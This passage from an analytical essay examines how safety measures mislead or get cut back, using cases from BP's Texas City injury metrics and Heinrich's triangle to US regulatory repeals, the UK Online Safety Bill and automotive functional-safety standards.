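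Bonuses were based on the same measures. About 30% of each refinery's bonus scheme depended on safety performance, but the Baker Panel found that BP had never included a target for process safety. A plant manager's target bonus was 40% of salary, so the safety portion was worth about 12% of salary, and a manager could earn all of it without improving process safety. Another 40% of the scheme depended on business results, which a refinery can improve in the short run by deferring maintenance.

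Some of BP's other figures were less reassuring. The panel obtained these for Texas City:

| | 2002 | 2003 | 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaks ("loss of containment") | 399 | 493 | 607 |
| Major incidents | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Overdue inspections | 2,105 | 1,641 | 1,788 |
| Reported near misses | 701 | 1,292 | 1,801 |

Part of the rise in leaks may reflect better reporting, since workers also reported many more near misses. But leaks had risen by half in two years and major incidents had also increased, so the rise needed an explanation. In 2003 BP's safety staff told the board committee that they would start monitoring leaks and overdue inspections, but their report the following year included neither figure. Staff also combined the refineries' data as they passed it up the company, so executives reading the formal reports could not see Texas City's figures separately.

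BP had already learned about this problem after three accidents at its Grangemouth complex in Scotland in 2000. The British regulator found that the company had drawn wrong conclusions from its injury rates, and BP acknowledged that an improving rate could give a false sense of security.

It happened again in April 2010, when the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig that BP had hired from Transocean, exploded in the Gulf of Mexico and killed 11 workers. *Process-safety oversights highlighted in Deepwater and Texas City* (Safety and Health Practitioner, 2012) reports the CSB's preliminary finding that the companies, their trade associations and the regulators had put too much weight on injury data. The rig's safety documents focused on dangers such as working at height and dealt poorly with the possibility of a major accident. Both explosions coincided with events to celebrate workers' good injury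 records. Such events are common, so the coincidence is weak evidence about the cause, but it suggests that the companies believed they were operating safely. In 2011 Transocean told shareholders that, despite the deaths, 2010 had been its best year for safety performance by its own statistical measures.

### Heinrich's triangle

Relying on injury rates made sense to people who believed that small and large accidents rise and fall together. People usually trace this belief to Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company. In *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931) he estimated that, of every 330 similar accidents, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause a minor injury and one causes a serious one. Safety managers draw these numbers as a triangle with the serious injury at the top. In 1969 Frank Bird used about 1.75 million accident reports to draw a similar triangle with different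 ratios. Nobody can check Heinrich's numbers, because his records have not survived.

The triangle combines two claims. The first, that minor accidents are more common than serious ones, is true almost everywhere. The second, that preventing minor accidents prevents a proportionate number of serious ones, is true only if they have the same causes. Whether someone who falls from a ladder bruises an arm or breaks their neck is a matter of luck, so preventing half the falls should prevent roughly half the deaths. But mopping floors and putting up warning signs to prevent slips won't stop a corroded pipe from exploding. Heinrich himself was writing about similar accidents, and his ratio is no reason to expect that fewer slips will mean fewer explosions.

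Even among events of the same type, the ratio depends on what people report. The Baker Panel compared reported near misses with major incidents over about six years and found ratios of 36 to one at the Carson refinery in California and 1,770 to one at Cherry Point in Washington state. Cherry Point reported about 295 near misses a year, while Toledo, in Ohio, reported only 48. The panel's interviews suggested that safety culture was very strong at Cherry Point and weak at Toledo, the opposite of what a manager would conclude by taking the triangle literally. The most likely explanation for much of the difference is that workers at Cherry Point were more willing to report what went wrong. Rewarding managers for few reported near misses would therefore discourage reports that managers need.

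### An index that improves as danger grows

A plant's injury rate can fall while its risk of disaster rises. In an invented example, a plant has 1,000 workers, and nearly all its recorded injuries are slips or similar mishaps. Better boots and cleaner floors cut these by 20%, so the injury rate falls from 1.0 to 0.8 per 100 workers. Meanwhile, the plant postpones inspections, and the yearly chance of an explosion that would kill 15 people rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100.

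Expected deaths from explosions rise from 0.015 to 0.15 a year. If one recorded injury in 1,000 is fatal, expected deaths from everyday accidents fall from 0.01 to 0.008 a year. Total expected deaths therefore rise more than sixfold, from 0.025 to 0.158 a year, while the injury rate falls by a fifth. In 99 years out of 100 there is no explosion, so the index shows only the fall in injuries.

Waiting for experience to correct the mistake doesn't help much, because a year without an explosion is almost as likely at the new level of risk (99%) as at the old one (99.9%). A manager who runs the more dangerous plant for five years has a 95% chance of seeing no explosion. The plant would have to run for about 69 years to have an even chance of at least one.

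The campaign against slips was still worthwhile, since two fewer people get hurt each year, but its result is not evidence about the valves. A single index that gave each death its proper weight would not solve the problem either. It would count deaths from an explosion only after the explosion had happened, so managers need information about the condition of the equipment.

### Do everyday injuries predict major accidents?

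The two kinds of safety may still be connected. A company that trains its staff, listens to complaints and repairs things promptly might prevent both slips and explosions. The Baker Panel itself thought that most accidents of both kinds come from flaws in the systems plants use to prevent them. If good management helps prevent both, a low injury rate could be a useful, though indirect, sign of it.

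*Linking OII and RMP data* (Elliott, Kleindorfer and colleagues, 2008) tested this on American chemical facilities. The EPA required facilities that held large amounts of any of 140 toxic or flammable chemicals to report their accidents from the previous five years. OSHA separately collected records of work injuries and illnesses. The researchers matched the two sets of records from 1996 to 2000 for 1,086 facilities, mostly by street address. The matched facilities closely resembled the eligible ones that the researchers could not match.

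Ninety-five facilities had a chemical accident that injured someone. Fifty-three had one that caused a death, at least $100,000 of damage, environmental harm, or an order for people to evacuate or stay indoors. Before adjustment, everyday injury rates were 2% lower at facilities with an accident of the first kind than at those without one, and 24% lower at facilities with an accident of the second kind. Both differences are the opposite of what the triangle predicts.

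But that comparison mixes very different businesses. Poultry processors have high injury rates and relatively small stocks of dangerous chemicals, while petrochemical plants have low injury rates and large stocks. To allow for this, the researchers gave each facility a hazard score. For every listed chemical on the site, they compared the largest quantity held with the EPA's threshold for reporting, and added up the results:

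total hazard = sum of log₂(largest quantity ÷ threshold quantity).

A facility that holds four times the threshold quantity of one chemical scores 2, and each further doubling adds 1.

They then used logistic regression, which relates the odds of an event to several factors at once, to estimate how the odds of an accident varied with the injury rate at a given hazard score. The odds are the probability that an accident happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. An odds ratio of 2 at some injury rate means the odds of an accident there are twice the average. Because the relationship might not be linear, they fitted a flexible curve and plotted an odds ratio for each injury rate instead of reporting a single figure.

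After the adjustment, Elliott and colleagues found no statistically significant relationship between injury rates and accidents in either direction. If the two were unrelated, chance alone would produce a pattern at least as strong about 14% of the time for accidents with injuries and 9% of the time for the other group, both above the usual 5% threshold. There was weak evidence that facilities with more than 10 recorded injuries a year per 100 workers, about three times the average, had more chemical accidents that hurt people. Separate analyses of 335 food processors and 228 chemical manufacturers gave similar results and were no more conclusive.

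The researchers found no support for treating a low injury rate as sufficient evidence of a low risk of major accidents, and only marginal support for treating a high rate as a warning. The data included so few accidents that the study could easily have missed a moderate relationship. It also provides little direct evidence about disasters on the scale of Texas City, because only about three of the matched facilities had a fatal accident. The result still undermines the claim that a low injury rate proves a plant won't explode. Isadore Rosenthal, a co-author, sat on the Baker Panel, so the study and the panel are not entirely separate sources.

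Later tests have given the triangle more support where the hazards are alike. Patrick Yorio and Susan Moore used records from more than 25,000 American mining establishments and reported in 2018 that lesser injuries at a site helped predict later deaths there. Most of those deaths probably came from everyday hazards that also cause lesser injuries, such as vehicles and machinery. Linda Bellamy examined about 23,000 serious accidents in the Netherlands and found in 2015 that the proportion of victims who died varied greatly between types of hazard. She concluded that people can learn about larger accidents from smaller ones if they compare accidents involving the same type of hazard.

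Other comparisons contradict the triangle. In the Finnish construction industry, Antti Saloniemi and Hanna Oksanen found that fatal accidents tended to be more frequent when other accidents were less frequent. Arnold Barnett and Alexander Wang found that passengers on American airlines with more minor incidents had, if anything, a lower risk of being killed. Differences in reporting may explain part of both results, but that is another reason to be cautious about an index that depends on reports.

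A single plant's injury rate also varies a lot by chance. In the invented example, the plant recorded ten injuries one year and eight the year after its campaign. If the true average were still ten, chance alone would produce eight or fewer about one year in three. Matthew Hallowell and colleagues studied 17 years of records from companies in a construction research alliance and reported in 2021 that 96% to 98% of the variation in the recordable injury rate was random. They found no discernible association between that rate and deaths. A company that pays bonuses for a one-year fall in the rate therefore often rewards luck. Rates are more reliable when measured across much larger organisations or over longer periods.

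These doubts have not changed many specialists' minds. Rodríguez, Payne and colleagues (2011), in *The impact of the BP baker report*, surveyed subscribers to a process-safety mailing list two years after the Baker Panel's report. Among the 331 who had read at least some of the report, 77% thought that personal and process safety were positively related, and only 12% thought they were unrelated. Only about one subscriber in thirteen answered the survey, so the percentages are rough. The majority may be right about good management in general, but it is dangerous to infer the state of a relief valve from the number of minor injuries.

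### Initiative overload and safety clutter

Crowding out is a separate problem. Unlike the false reassurance discussed so far, it arises only when money and staff are scarce.

The Baker Panel's best evidence of crowding out was what refinery managers called "initiative overload". BP's head office had sent its refineries a long series of programmes, including a standard on driving, another on controlling hazardous work, and others on environmental compliance. Each required plans, analyses and progress reports, but the refineries received no extra money and little guidance on which programmes mattered most. Workers at all five refineries said the paperwork kept them from concentrating on safety and operations. Many thought the driving standard made little sense in a refinery and distracted managers and safety staff from process safety.

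An inspection engineer can lose much of their inspection time without anyone making an unreasonable demand. If each of ten initiatives takes the engineer two hours a week, together they use up half of a 40-hour week. Each initiative seems small to the person who proposed it, and nobody has decided to halve the number of inspections.

The panel found that the initiatives had overloaded staff "to the possible detriment of process safety", but it did not trace any accident to them. Some of the initiatives were themselves about process safety, such as a standard on keeping equipment sound, and others were purely commercial. Personal safety was therefore only one of several demands on the engineers' time. Working out how much each had displaced would require records of how the engineers spent their hours.

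A focus on common accidents can also affect how a company investigates rare ones. BP investigated slips and explosions with the same checklist of causes, and some of its training materials used only personal accidents as examples. The panel thought this could bias investigators towards human error and away from engineering and management. An outside auditor sampled investigation reports from Texas City in 2006 and found that about 15% listed poor judgement as an underlying cause and went no further. People who mainly investigate falls may become good at spotting careless behaviour but lose the habit of asking why a tower could overfill.

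Drew Rae, David Provan and colleagues described one source of such overload in *Safety clutter* (2018), their term for procedures, documents, roles and activities that people carry out in the name of safety but that do not make the actual work safer. Clutter can build up when two departments require separate forms about the same hazard, or when a company applies a rule written for one dangerous task to every task or specifies a procedure in far more detail than the work needs. It persists because adding a safety rule is easier than removing one. Adding a useless form annoys some colleagues, but if a manager removes a form, people may blame that manager for the next accident, whether or not the form would have prevented it.

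The evidence for clutter is mainly qualitative. Rae and Provan's group used examples from organisations to show that clutter exists, but these don't establish how common it is. In 2022 Jop Havinga, Mohammed Ibrahim Shire and Rae studied "Take 5" cards, short risk assessments that workers fill in before a task, and found little sign that the cards directly improved how people managed risk. The Baker Panel cites a 2004 consultant's report in which employees at Toledo said that safety policies and programmes were "reaching a saturation point". Nobody has shown that plants have fewer explosions after removing clutter, and a study of this would, like Elliott's, have too few accidents to analyse.

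Clutter is also hard to identify in advance. A check that finds nothing for a thousand days may be useless, or it may later catch an overfilling tower. Workers can judge well whether one form duplicates another, but they are less good at judging whether a check protects against an event none of them has seen. Companies can safely start by removing duplicate forms, but they should be slower to remove rarely useful checks on equipment that can kill many people.

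### Two old hazards under one name

Texas City is a poor example of a safety concept that widened too far, because personal safety was already part of the concept. Factory inspectors were enforcing rules on fencing machinery in the 1840s, well before modern process-safety law. *Predicting and Confirming the Effectiveness of Systems for Managing Low-Probability Chemical Process Risks* (Rosenthal, Kleindorfer and Elliott, 2006) traces that law to disasters such as the 1974 explosion at Flixborough in England, which killed 28 people. OSHA issued a separate process-safety rule in 1992, thirteen years before Texas City. BP's managers could therefore have distinguished the two hazards, but they kept using one word, and largely one index, for both.

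Widening can still cause the same problem. Suppose the invented plant, with its eight injuries a year, starts counting strain injuries and finds ten, which raises its index to 18. If better chairs and lifting equipment then halve the strain injuries, the index falls by 28%, although neither slips nor the risk of explosion has changed. As a company adds common harms to a shared index, changes in the index reveal less about the rare one. This is a reason to report the harms separately while still counting strain injuries.

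Cost-cutting is a competing explanation for what went wrong. BP had already recorded leaks and overdue inspections, so managers had some better information than the injury rate. The Baker Panel could not establish whether BP had ever deliberately withheld money from safety projects. But some executives acknowledged that the company had underinvested in several refineries, and the chief executive, John Browne, spoke of a "make do" mentality that had blinded people to risks. A company under pressure to save money might have neglected its equipment whatever safety measure it used. The improving injury rate probably made the neglect easier to overlook, but we cannot tell from one case how much difference it made.

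BP's Cherry Point refinery offers a partial comparison with Texas City, since it had the same owner, reporting system and bonus framework. Yet 83% of Cherry Point's employees in jobs related to process safety said that their refinery had a long-term commitment to improving process safety that short-term financial goals did not compromise, compared with 56% at Texas City. Local managers and habits evidently mattered, and a misleading index did not lead every plant to neglect its core hazard. Cherry Point also reported almost no overdue inspections from 2000 to 2006, but the panel's consultants found several overdue vessels, many overdue pipe inspections, and relief valves that the refinery was not testing often enough. A measure of process safety can also mislead if managers allow too long between inspections.

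## How courts and legislatures cut a widened remit back

A public body usually loses authority over a hazard only when someone passes a law, wins a case or publishes a rule, which leaves a record of who objected and what they removed. A company can neglect a hazard without telling anyone, as BP did with its overdue inspections. The public records help with the fourth of the earlier tests, whether a body's authority survives its growth. A reversal may have happened because the body went beyond its statute or its evidence, or because it upset people with the power to stop it, who would have objected however narrow its remit was.

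### The ergonomics rule

OSHA issued its ergonomics rule on 14 November 2000, a week after a presidential election whose result was still in dispute. The rule took effect on 16 January 2001, four days before George W. Bush became president. According to OSHA's removal notice, *Ergonomics Program* (2001), the Senate voted against the rule on 6 March and the House on 7 March, and Bush signed the repeal on 20 March.

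Congress used the Congressional Review Act of 1996, which gives it a limited time to reject a new federal rule. The Act caps debate in the Senate, so a minority cannot filibuster and a simple majority is enough. Congress had never overturned a rule this way before, mainly because a president will normally veto the rejection of a rule that his own administration has just issued. The Act is therefore most useful just after the White House changes party. It does not allow Congress to reject only part of a rule.

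The Senate voted 56 to 44 against the rule and the House 223 to 206, according to the trade magazine ISHN, so nine House members could have saved it by changing sides. A coalition of 51 industry associations opposed the rule, and the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, defended it. Food Engineering reported that OSHA expected the rule to cost employers $4.5 billion and to bring annual savings of $9 billion in medical and other costs. It also reported that industry groups said compliance could cost as much as $100 billion.

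Opponents of OSHA's ergonomics rule objected to more than its cost. The rule required employers to keep paying workers with strain injuries most or all of their earnings for up to 90 days while they recovered or did lighter work. The law that created OSHA forbids it to interfere with workers' compensation, which the states run, and opponents argued in the Congressional Record that the rule would set up a rival federal scheme. They also warned that employers could be held responsible for injuries workers got playing softball. OSHA had a fair answer on pay, because an appeals court had accepted similar protection in its lead standard in 1980. No court decided whether that answer was good enough for the ergonomics rule, because Congress overturned the rule first.

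In *Statement on Signing Legislation To Repeal Federal Ergonomics Regulations*, Bush (2001) called the repealed rule "overly broad" and its benefits uncertain, and promised a comprehensive approach to the problem. Supporters of repeal had told the House that OSHA could still write a better rule. But the Congressional Review Act bars an agency from reissuing a rejected rule in "substantially the same" form unless Congress specifically authorises it. Because the Act does not define that phrase, an agency could spend years on a second rule and then lose it in court for resembling the first.

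OSHA still had no ergonomics standard in 2024, according to GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2024), a report by Congress's audit office. Inspectors had to rely on the "general duty clause", a sentence in the 1970 Act that requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards likely to cause death or serious physical harm. To use it, OSHA has to prove four things:

- The employer exposed workers to a hazard.
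- The hazard was a recognised one.
- It was causing, or likely to cause, death or serious physical harm.
- There was a feasible and useful way to correct it.

With a specific standard, an inspector would mainly have to show that the employer had broken it.

Serious injuries in general warehousing rose from 4.0 to 4.8 per 100 full-time workers between 2018 and 2022, while the rate for all private industry barely changed. Overexertion caused about half of all serious injuries in general warehouses in 2021 and 2022. Yet GAO found that OSHA cited warehouse and delivery companies for more than 2,500 violations over six years, and only 11 of them included ergonomic hazards. The missing standard only partly explains why there were so few citations, because OSHA's inspectors also had little training in ergonomics and unclear guidance. No one can say how many of these injuries the rule would have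 prevented.

Even a successful case may cost an employer little. In 2024 the Department of Labor cited a warehouse in Fairfield where injuries serious enough to keep workers from their normal jobs were about four times as common as in the industry overall. The department proposed $41,483 in penalties for three violations, only one of which was ergonomic.

The repeal left OSHA's rules on machinery, falls and chemicals in place. Nearly all of the damage was to work on the newer harm.

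### Gun research at the CDC

The ergonomics rule covered most of the American economy, but the CDC's gun research programme was small, costing $2.6 million a year. In a CDC-funded study in 1993, the physician Arthur Kellermann and colleagues compared people killed in their homes with neighbours of similar age, sex and race. They found that keeping a gun was associated with nearly three times the odds of being killed at home. People who already feared an attack may have been more likely to buy a gun, which could explain part of the difference.

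The National Rifle Association (NRA) then began a campaign against what it called "anti-gun propaganda" at the CDC's injury centre, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *How the NRA Suppressed Gun Violence Research*. In 1996 Jay Dickey, a congressman who described himself as the NRA's "point man", added a sentence to a spending bill barring the CDC from using its injury-prevention money "to advocate or promote gun control". Congress also cut the agency's budget by $2.6 million, exactly what it had spent on gun research the year before, as the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health notes. That money went to other health research, such as work on traumatic brain injury, the gun researcher Garen Wintemute told Good Morning America.

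The Dickey Amendment did not forbid research, but *Scientific Publications on Firearms in Youth Before and After Congressional Action*, by Ladapo, Rodwin and colleagues, says that it left officials and researchers unsure what they could study. Officials could not know what a study would find when they approved it, and if it found that guns were dangerous, critics could call it advocacy. That could lead to another budget cut, so the safest choice was to fund nothing. In 2011 Congress extended the amendment's wording to other health agencies, including the National Institutes of Health (NIH), according to the Joint Economic Committee's *Gun Violence*.

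HuffPost, citing a letter in a medical journal, reported that publications on firearm violence fell by 64% between 1998 and 2012. A researcher who entered the field around 2010 told The Politic (*The Right to Research*) that fewer than ten people in public health then worked on it full time. Guns killed more than 30,000 Americans in 2010. Some of the decline may have had other causes, since gun murders fell steeply in the 1990s and other subjects may have seemed more urgent. A programme of $2.6 million could not have paid for most of the missing papers, so if the amendment caused the decline, it did so mainly by discouraging people from entering the field.

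Some researchers kept studying firearms without federal money. In a 2024 review of firearm research, 47% of the papers reported no funding and only 11% had money from the CDC, according to Medical Xpress (2024).

In 2018 Congress clarified that the CDC could study the causes of gun violence. Daniel Webster, a gun researcher at Johns Hopkins, told PolitiFact that this changed nothing, because the Dickey Amendment had never banned such research and the clarification came with no money. David Hemenway, a gun researcher at Harvard, correctly predicted that there would be very little funding a year later. In December 2019 Congress provided $25 million, split between the CDC and the NIH, and the agencies awarded the first grants in 2020. Jay Dickey, the amendment's sponsor, had told HuffPost some years earlier that he regretted stopping the research.

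Congress restored the money without removing the sentence about gun control. The CDC's work on infections, its original purpose, had continued throughout, as had most of its other injury research. But the gap in funding lasted 23 years, longer than many research careers, and new funding could not bring back people who had trained in other fields.

### COVID-19 and the limits of the workplace

On 5 November 2021 OSHA ordered employers with at least 100 workers to make sure that each worker either was vaccinated against COVID-19 or took a weekly test and wore a mask at work. The order covered about 84 million people. OSHA issued it under a power to set emergency standards without the usual public consultation. The agency can use that power only when employees face a "grave danger" from harmful agents or new hazards. It expected the standard to save over 6,500 lives and prevent over 250,000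 hospital admissions in six months.

In *National Federation of Independent Business v. Department of Labor* (2022), usually called *NFIB v. OSHA*, the U.S. Supreme Court blocked the standard by six votes to three. The majority reasoned that an agency has only the powers Congress gives it, and that Congress must clearly authorize an agency to decide matters of vast economic and political significance. The 1970 Act refers repeatedly to "occupational" hazards. People catch COVID-19 at work, but it also spreads at home, in schools and at sports events, so the majority held that in most workplaces "it is not an occupational hazard". If OSHA could regulate any danger that people also meet during working hours, it could regulate crime and air pollution too.

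The majority left OSHA some authority over the virus, for example to protect researchers who handle it or people in especially crowded workplaces. It objected that the standard did not distinguish these jobs from others and treated most lifeguards the same as medics and meatpackers. The standard exempted people who worked only outdoors, but OSHA estimated that only 9% of landscapers and groundskeepers would qualify.

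The dissenters, Justices Breyer, Sotomayor and Kagan, argued that the emergency provision covered the virus as a harmful agent and a new hazard, and that nothing in its text limited it to dangers found only at work. OSHA has long had rules on fire, faulty wiring, emergency exits, noise and drinking water, all of which can also hurt people in schools and hotels. They also argued that work makes infection more likely, because people share indoor air for hours and cannot choose how close they sit to others. OSHA had collected hundreds of reports of outbreaks at work, including in shops and ordinary offices.

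Suppose an office worker has a 10% chance of catching the virus over a winter, and three percentage points of that come from colleagues. The dissenters would let OSHA act on that part of the risk, because conditions at work create it. The majority would ask whether the office is more dangerous than daily life in general, and would probably answer that it is not.

The majority answered the comparison with fire rules by noting that a worker cannot undo a vaccination at the end of the day. The dissenters replied that employers could choose masks and tests instead. They could, but a worker whose employer insisted on vaccination had no right to that alternative. The dissenters' examples are hard to answer on the wording of the Act. The majority's better argument is that the standard was too broad, since OSHA could have based a narrower one on differences between jobs that its own evidence described.

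On the same day, the Court voted five to four to let the government require vaccination at health facilities that take part in Medicare and Medicaid, the main public insurance programmes, as SCOTUSblog's *Biden v. Missouri* records. Congress had authorised the health secretary to set conditions for these facilities in the interest of their patients' "health and safety", according to NAAG, the association of state attorneys general. A nurse with COVID-19 can infect those patients.

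OSHA withdrew its standard later that month. Labor Secretary Marty Walsh said the agency would use its existing authority to protect workers and cited the general duty clause, Safety+Health reported. That older authority was also being challenged, in a lawsuit that began before the vaccine ruling. An Ohio contractor, Allstates Refractory, argued that Congress had given OSHA so much discretion over safety standards that the whole grant was unconstitutional. An appeals court rejected this by two votes to one in 2023, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2024. If the courts had agreed that the power was too broad, OSHA could have lost its ability to write rules on falls and machinery.

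### "Legal but harmful" speech in Britain

Before the Online Safety Bill became law, the British government removed the largest platforms' duties about content that was lawful but harmful to adults, such as some material on self-harm and eating disorders. The bill, first published in 2021, also covered illegal content and the protection of children. Under the March 2022 version, the largest platforms would have had to assess the risks from types of harmful content that ministers listed and say in their terms of service how they would treat it, but they would not have had to delete it.

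Critics expected platforms to remove lawful posts anyway, because a platform could face large fines for underestimating a risk but none for removing a lawful post. Kilcoyne's *The Online Safety Bill* (2022) describes this concern. According to SCL's *DCMS announces Online Safety Bill to return, with some amendments* (2022), free-speech groups and members of the public also objected that the bill created a "quasi-legal category" of speech.

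The duties were also weak on the third test, whether people can tell safe from unsafe. The bill described harmful content as posing a material risk of significant harm to an appreciable number of adults. Two moderators could disagree about whether a post about extreme dieting met that description, since the risk depends a lot on who reads it.

On 28 November 2022 the government announced that it would drop these duties. The culture secretary proposed a "triple shield" in their place (Donelan, 2022, *2022 Statement on the Online Safety Bill*). Platforms would have to remove illegal content, remove content that broke their own terms of service, and give adults tools to avoid certain lawful material. Users could filter out hate speech and encouragement of self-harm, for example, according to Brookings. The government also planned to make encouraging self-harm a crime, which would move the worst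 of this material into the illegal category, as the law firm Linklaters explains.

The government kept the protections for children and promised to strengthen them. Donelan called young people's safety the bill's main objective. Brookings says the changes were meant to ease the passage of the bill, which became law in October 2023. Of these cases, this is the best example of a cut that protected the core work. But adults vulnerable to such material now depend more on filters they have to switch on themselves.

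### Agencies that narrow their own remit

An agency's leaders can also argue for less authority. This happened twice in the United States in 2025 and 2026.

In 2007 the Supreme Court held in *Massachusetts v. EPA* that greenhouse gases count as air pollutants under the Clean Air Act. Two years later the EPA found that six of them endanger public health and welfare. This "endangerment finding" extended a law that people mainly associated with smog and soot to cover harm from climate change. It became the basis for limits on vehicle emissions, and an appeals court upheld it in 2012.

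The EPA proposed to withdraw the finding in 2025. According to *The Legal Case Against the EPA's Rescission of the Endangerment Finding*, it at first relied primarily on a report by five scientists known for their contrarian views on climate change. When it finalised the repeal on 12 February 2026, it mainly argued that the relevant section of the Act covers only pollution with regional effects, and that the link between vehicle emissions and health is too attenuated (Brasher and Malone, 2026, *The Future of Climate Change Regulation and Litigation After EPA's Repeal*). The agency repealed all its greenhouse-gas standards for vehicles at the same time.

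The change of argument affects how long the repeal could last. A later administration can revise a scientific judgement by publishing new evidence, but if the Supreme Court agrees that the Act does not cover global pollution, only Congress could restore the authority. The law firm Davis Polk (2026) thinks the repeal is ultimately meant to impede greenhouse-gas regulation under the Act more broadly. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Eliminating the Foundation* (2026) examines the repeal's potential tension with the 2007 decision.

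The repeal took effect in April 2026. By then, states, health and environmental groups, and some industry groups had asked the federal appeals court in Washington to send the repeal back to the EPA, according to E&E News' *Endangerment finding takes effect, spotlight shifts to courts*. The parties were still waiting for a briefing schedule in June, according to Jones Day's *Challenges to EPA's Repeal of the 2009 Endangerment Finding* (2026), and the Texas Public Policy Foundation, which supports the repeal, still listed the case as pending in September. The EPA had given up the authority in practice, but the Supreme Court was unlikely to decide before 2027 whether the EPA was right to do so.

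The other proposal concerns the general duty clause, which OSHA relies on for hazards that no specific standard covers. In 2010 a killer whale at SeaWorld in Florida killed its trainer, Dawn Brancheau, and OSHA cited the company under the clause. An appeals court upheld the citation in 2014. Brett Kavanaugh, then a judge on that court, dissented, arguing that OSHA had no authority over dangers intrinsic to a sport or show.

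On 1 July 2025 OSHA proposed to adopt much of his reasoning, as Jenner & Block's *OSHA’s Deregulatory Agenda Takes Shape* explains. The clause would no longer require employers to remove hazards that are inseparable from professional, athletic or entertainment work. According to a defence of the proposal in JD Supra's *OSHA’s Proposed General Duty Clause Modifications*, employers would still have to make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk. The Economic Policy Institute's *EPI comment on OSHA’s “Interpretation of the General Duty Clause” proposed rule* opposes any limit on the clause's scope. Construction Owners' *OSHA Proposal Targets Protections for “Inherently Risky” Jobs* (2026) reports that critics fear hundreds of thousands of workers, possibly including some in construction and manufacturing, could lose protection. The comment period closed in November 2025, and a 2026 alert by the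 law firm Haynes Boone still described the change as a proposal.

Governments can also narrow a body's stated purpose with no court involved, as Britain and the United States did in 2025 when they renamed their AI safety institutes.

### Overreach or powerful opponents

Weak evidence of harm does little to explain these cutbacks. NIOSH had already found strong evidence for some strain injuries when Congress repealed the ergonomics rule. The majority in *NFIB v. OSHA* did not dispute that the vaccine standard would save lives, and said that weighing lives against costs was not its job. The EPA eventually relied on the wording of a statute. Doubts about evidence did affect two of the disputes. Bush called the benefits of the ergonomics rule uncertain, and the NRA attacked the gun studies as propaganda, though Congress responded to those studies by cutting off the money for better ones.

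The two vaccine rulings come closest to a controlled comparison, because the court, the date and the disease were the same. The court allowed the rule with the narrower scope and clearer statutory basis, and blocked the other. Seven of the nine justices voted the same way on both rules, three for them and four against. Only Chief Justice Roberts and Justice Kavanaugh voted to block one and allow the other, so statutory fit seems to have decided the outcome by changing two votes. The rules also differed in how much support they had. Health workers and public health organisations overwhelmingly supported the one the court allowed, as the majority noted in a passage reproduced in George Washington University's *Biden v. Missouri; Becerra v. Louisiana*, while business groups and 27 states fought the other.

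Narrow measures are also challenged or weakened, so breadth does not seem to be the main problem. Gun research was a tiny programme. Victorian mill owners got Parliament to weaken a rule about fencing shafts that were visibly killing people. The SeaWorld citation concerned a death at work, the harm that OSHA most clearly exists to prevent. Before COVID-19, OSHA had issued nine emergency standards for dangers such as asbestos. People challenged six of them in court, and only one of those six survived in full. A narrow subject clearly did not protect these standards, but emergency standards are unusually hard to defend, so the losses are weak evidence about OSHA's ordinary rules.

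Broad safety measures can last for decades. OSHA's rules on fire and wiring apply to nearly every workplace, and few businesses see much to gain from campaigning against fire exit requirements. European directives on lifting and screen work have been in place since 1990.

The two explanations are connected, because a broad rule creates more opponents. A rule on lifting in meatpacking plants would have upset one industry, whereas the ergonomics rule united 51 trade associations. But the strength of the opposition does not explain the timing of the repeal. The evidence and the rule were the same in March 2001 as in November 2000, but the president had changed. Congress did not successfully use the Congressional Review Act again until 2017, after the White House had changed party and the new president's party controlled both chambers.

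Clear statutory authority therefore protects a body better in court than in a legislature, which can change the statute or withhold funding. Even in court, it may not be enough if the government no longer wants to defend that authority. How a body loses authority also affects how it could regain it.

| What was lost | How | What it would take to restore it |
|---|---|---|
| Ergonomics rule | Congress rejected the whole rule | A substantially different rule, or a new law |
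| CDC gun research | Congress cut the money and restricted its use | Money in each year's budget, which returned after 23 years |
| Vaccine-or-test standard | The Supreme Court blocked it | A narrower standard, or clear authority from Congress |
| Online duties for adults | The government amended its own bill | A new law |
| Greenhouse-gas finding | The EPA repealed it | A court ruling or a new finding, but a new law if the Supreme Court accepts the EPA's reading |

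Only the British government separated the disputed part from the rest before the measure took effect. Under the Congressional Review Act, American opponents of the ergonomics rule could not strike out the pay provisions and keep the limits on lifting. If OSHA had issued those parts as two rules, Congress would have had to vote on each, and the limits on lifting might have been harder to defeat.

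## How fields add a hazard under a separate name

Instead of stretching an existing word, a field can give a new hazard its own name, standard, indicators and staff. Engineers usually separate hazards because different hazards need different kinds of analysis, though splitting a rule in two can also save the less controversial half from a hostile legislature. Carmakers have separated hazards in detail, because within a few years they had to deal with steering that depends on software, cameras that misjudge what is in front of them, and hackers.

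### When the electronics malfunction

*Road vehicles — Functional safety* (ISO 26262, 2018) covers hazards caused by malfunctions in a car's electronics, such as a steering motor that turns the wheels by itself. It does not cover how well the electronics perform when they are working properly.

For each possible malfunction, engineers rate how badly it could hurt people (1 to 3), how often the car is in a situation where the malfunction would matter (1 to 4), and how hard it would be for the driver to avoid harm (1 to 3). In effect, they add up the ratings. A total of 10 puts the hazard at level D, the strictest of four integrity levels, and a total of 7 puts it at level A, the mildest. Below 7, ordinary quality control is enough. Steering that turns by itself on a motorway scores 3 + 4 + 3 = 10. A fault that can only cause a gentle, easily avoided bump while parking might score 1 + 4 + 1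 = 6.

The level determines how much testing, backup equipment and independent review the system needs. At level D, dangerous random hardware failures should occur less than once in 100 million hours of operation. If a million owners each drove 300 hours a year, that limit would allow about three such failures a year among them.

The standard's first edition, from 2011, applied only to passenger cars of up to 3.5 tonnes. The second added trucks, buses and motorcycles, but its introduction changed "system safety" objectives to "functional safety" objectives, a more precise description of the hazards the standard covers.

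### When nothing has malfunctioned

In May 2016 a Tesla using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, drove into the side of a white trailer crossing a Florida highway, killing the Tesla's driver. Tesla said that neither Autopilot nor the driver had noticed the trailer against the bright sky. American regulators closed their investigation the following January without identifying a defect. Every part of the car may have worked as designed, so engineers looking only for malfunctions could easily have missed this hazard.

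ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers hazards of this kind. These hazards arise when the specification is inadequate, for example because nobody required the car to brake for a trailer crossing its path, or when the equipment performs too poorly, such as a camera that can't distinguish white paint from bright sky. The standard also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as a driver who stops watching the road, but excludes deliberate abuse.

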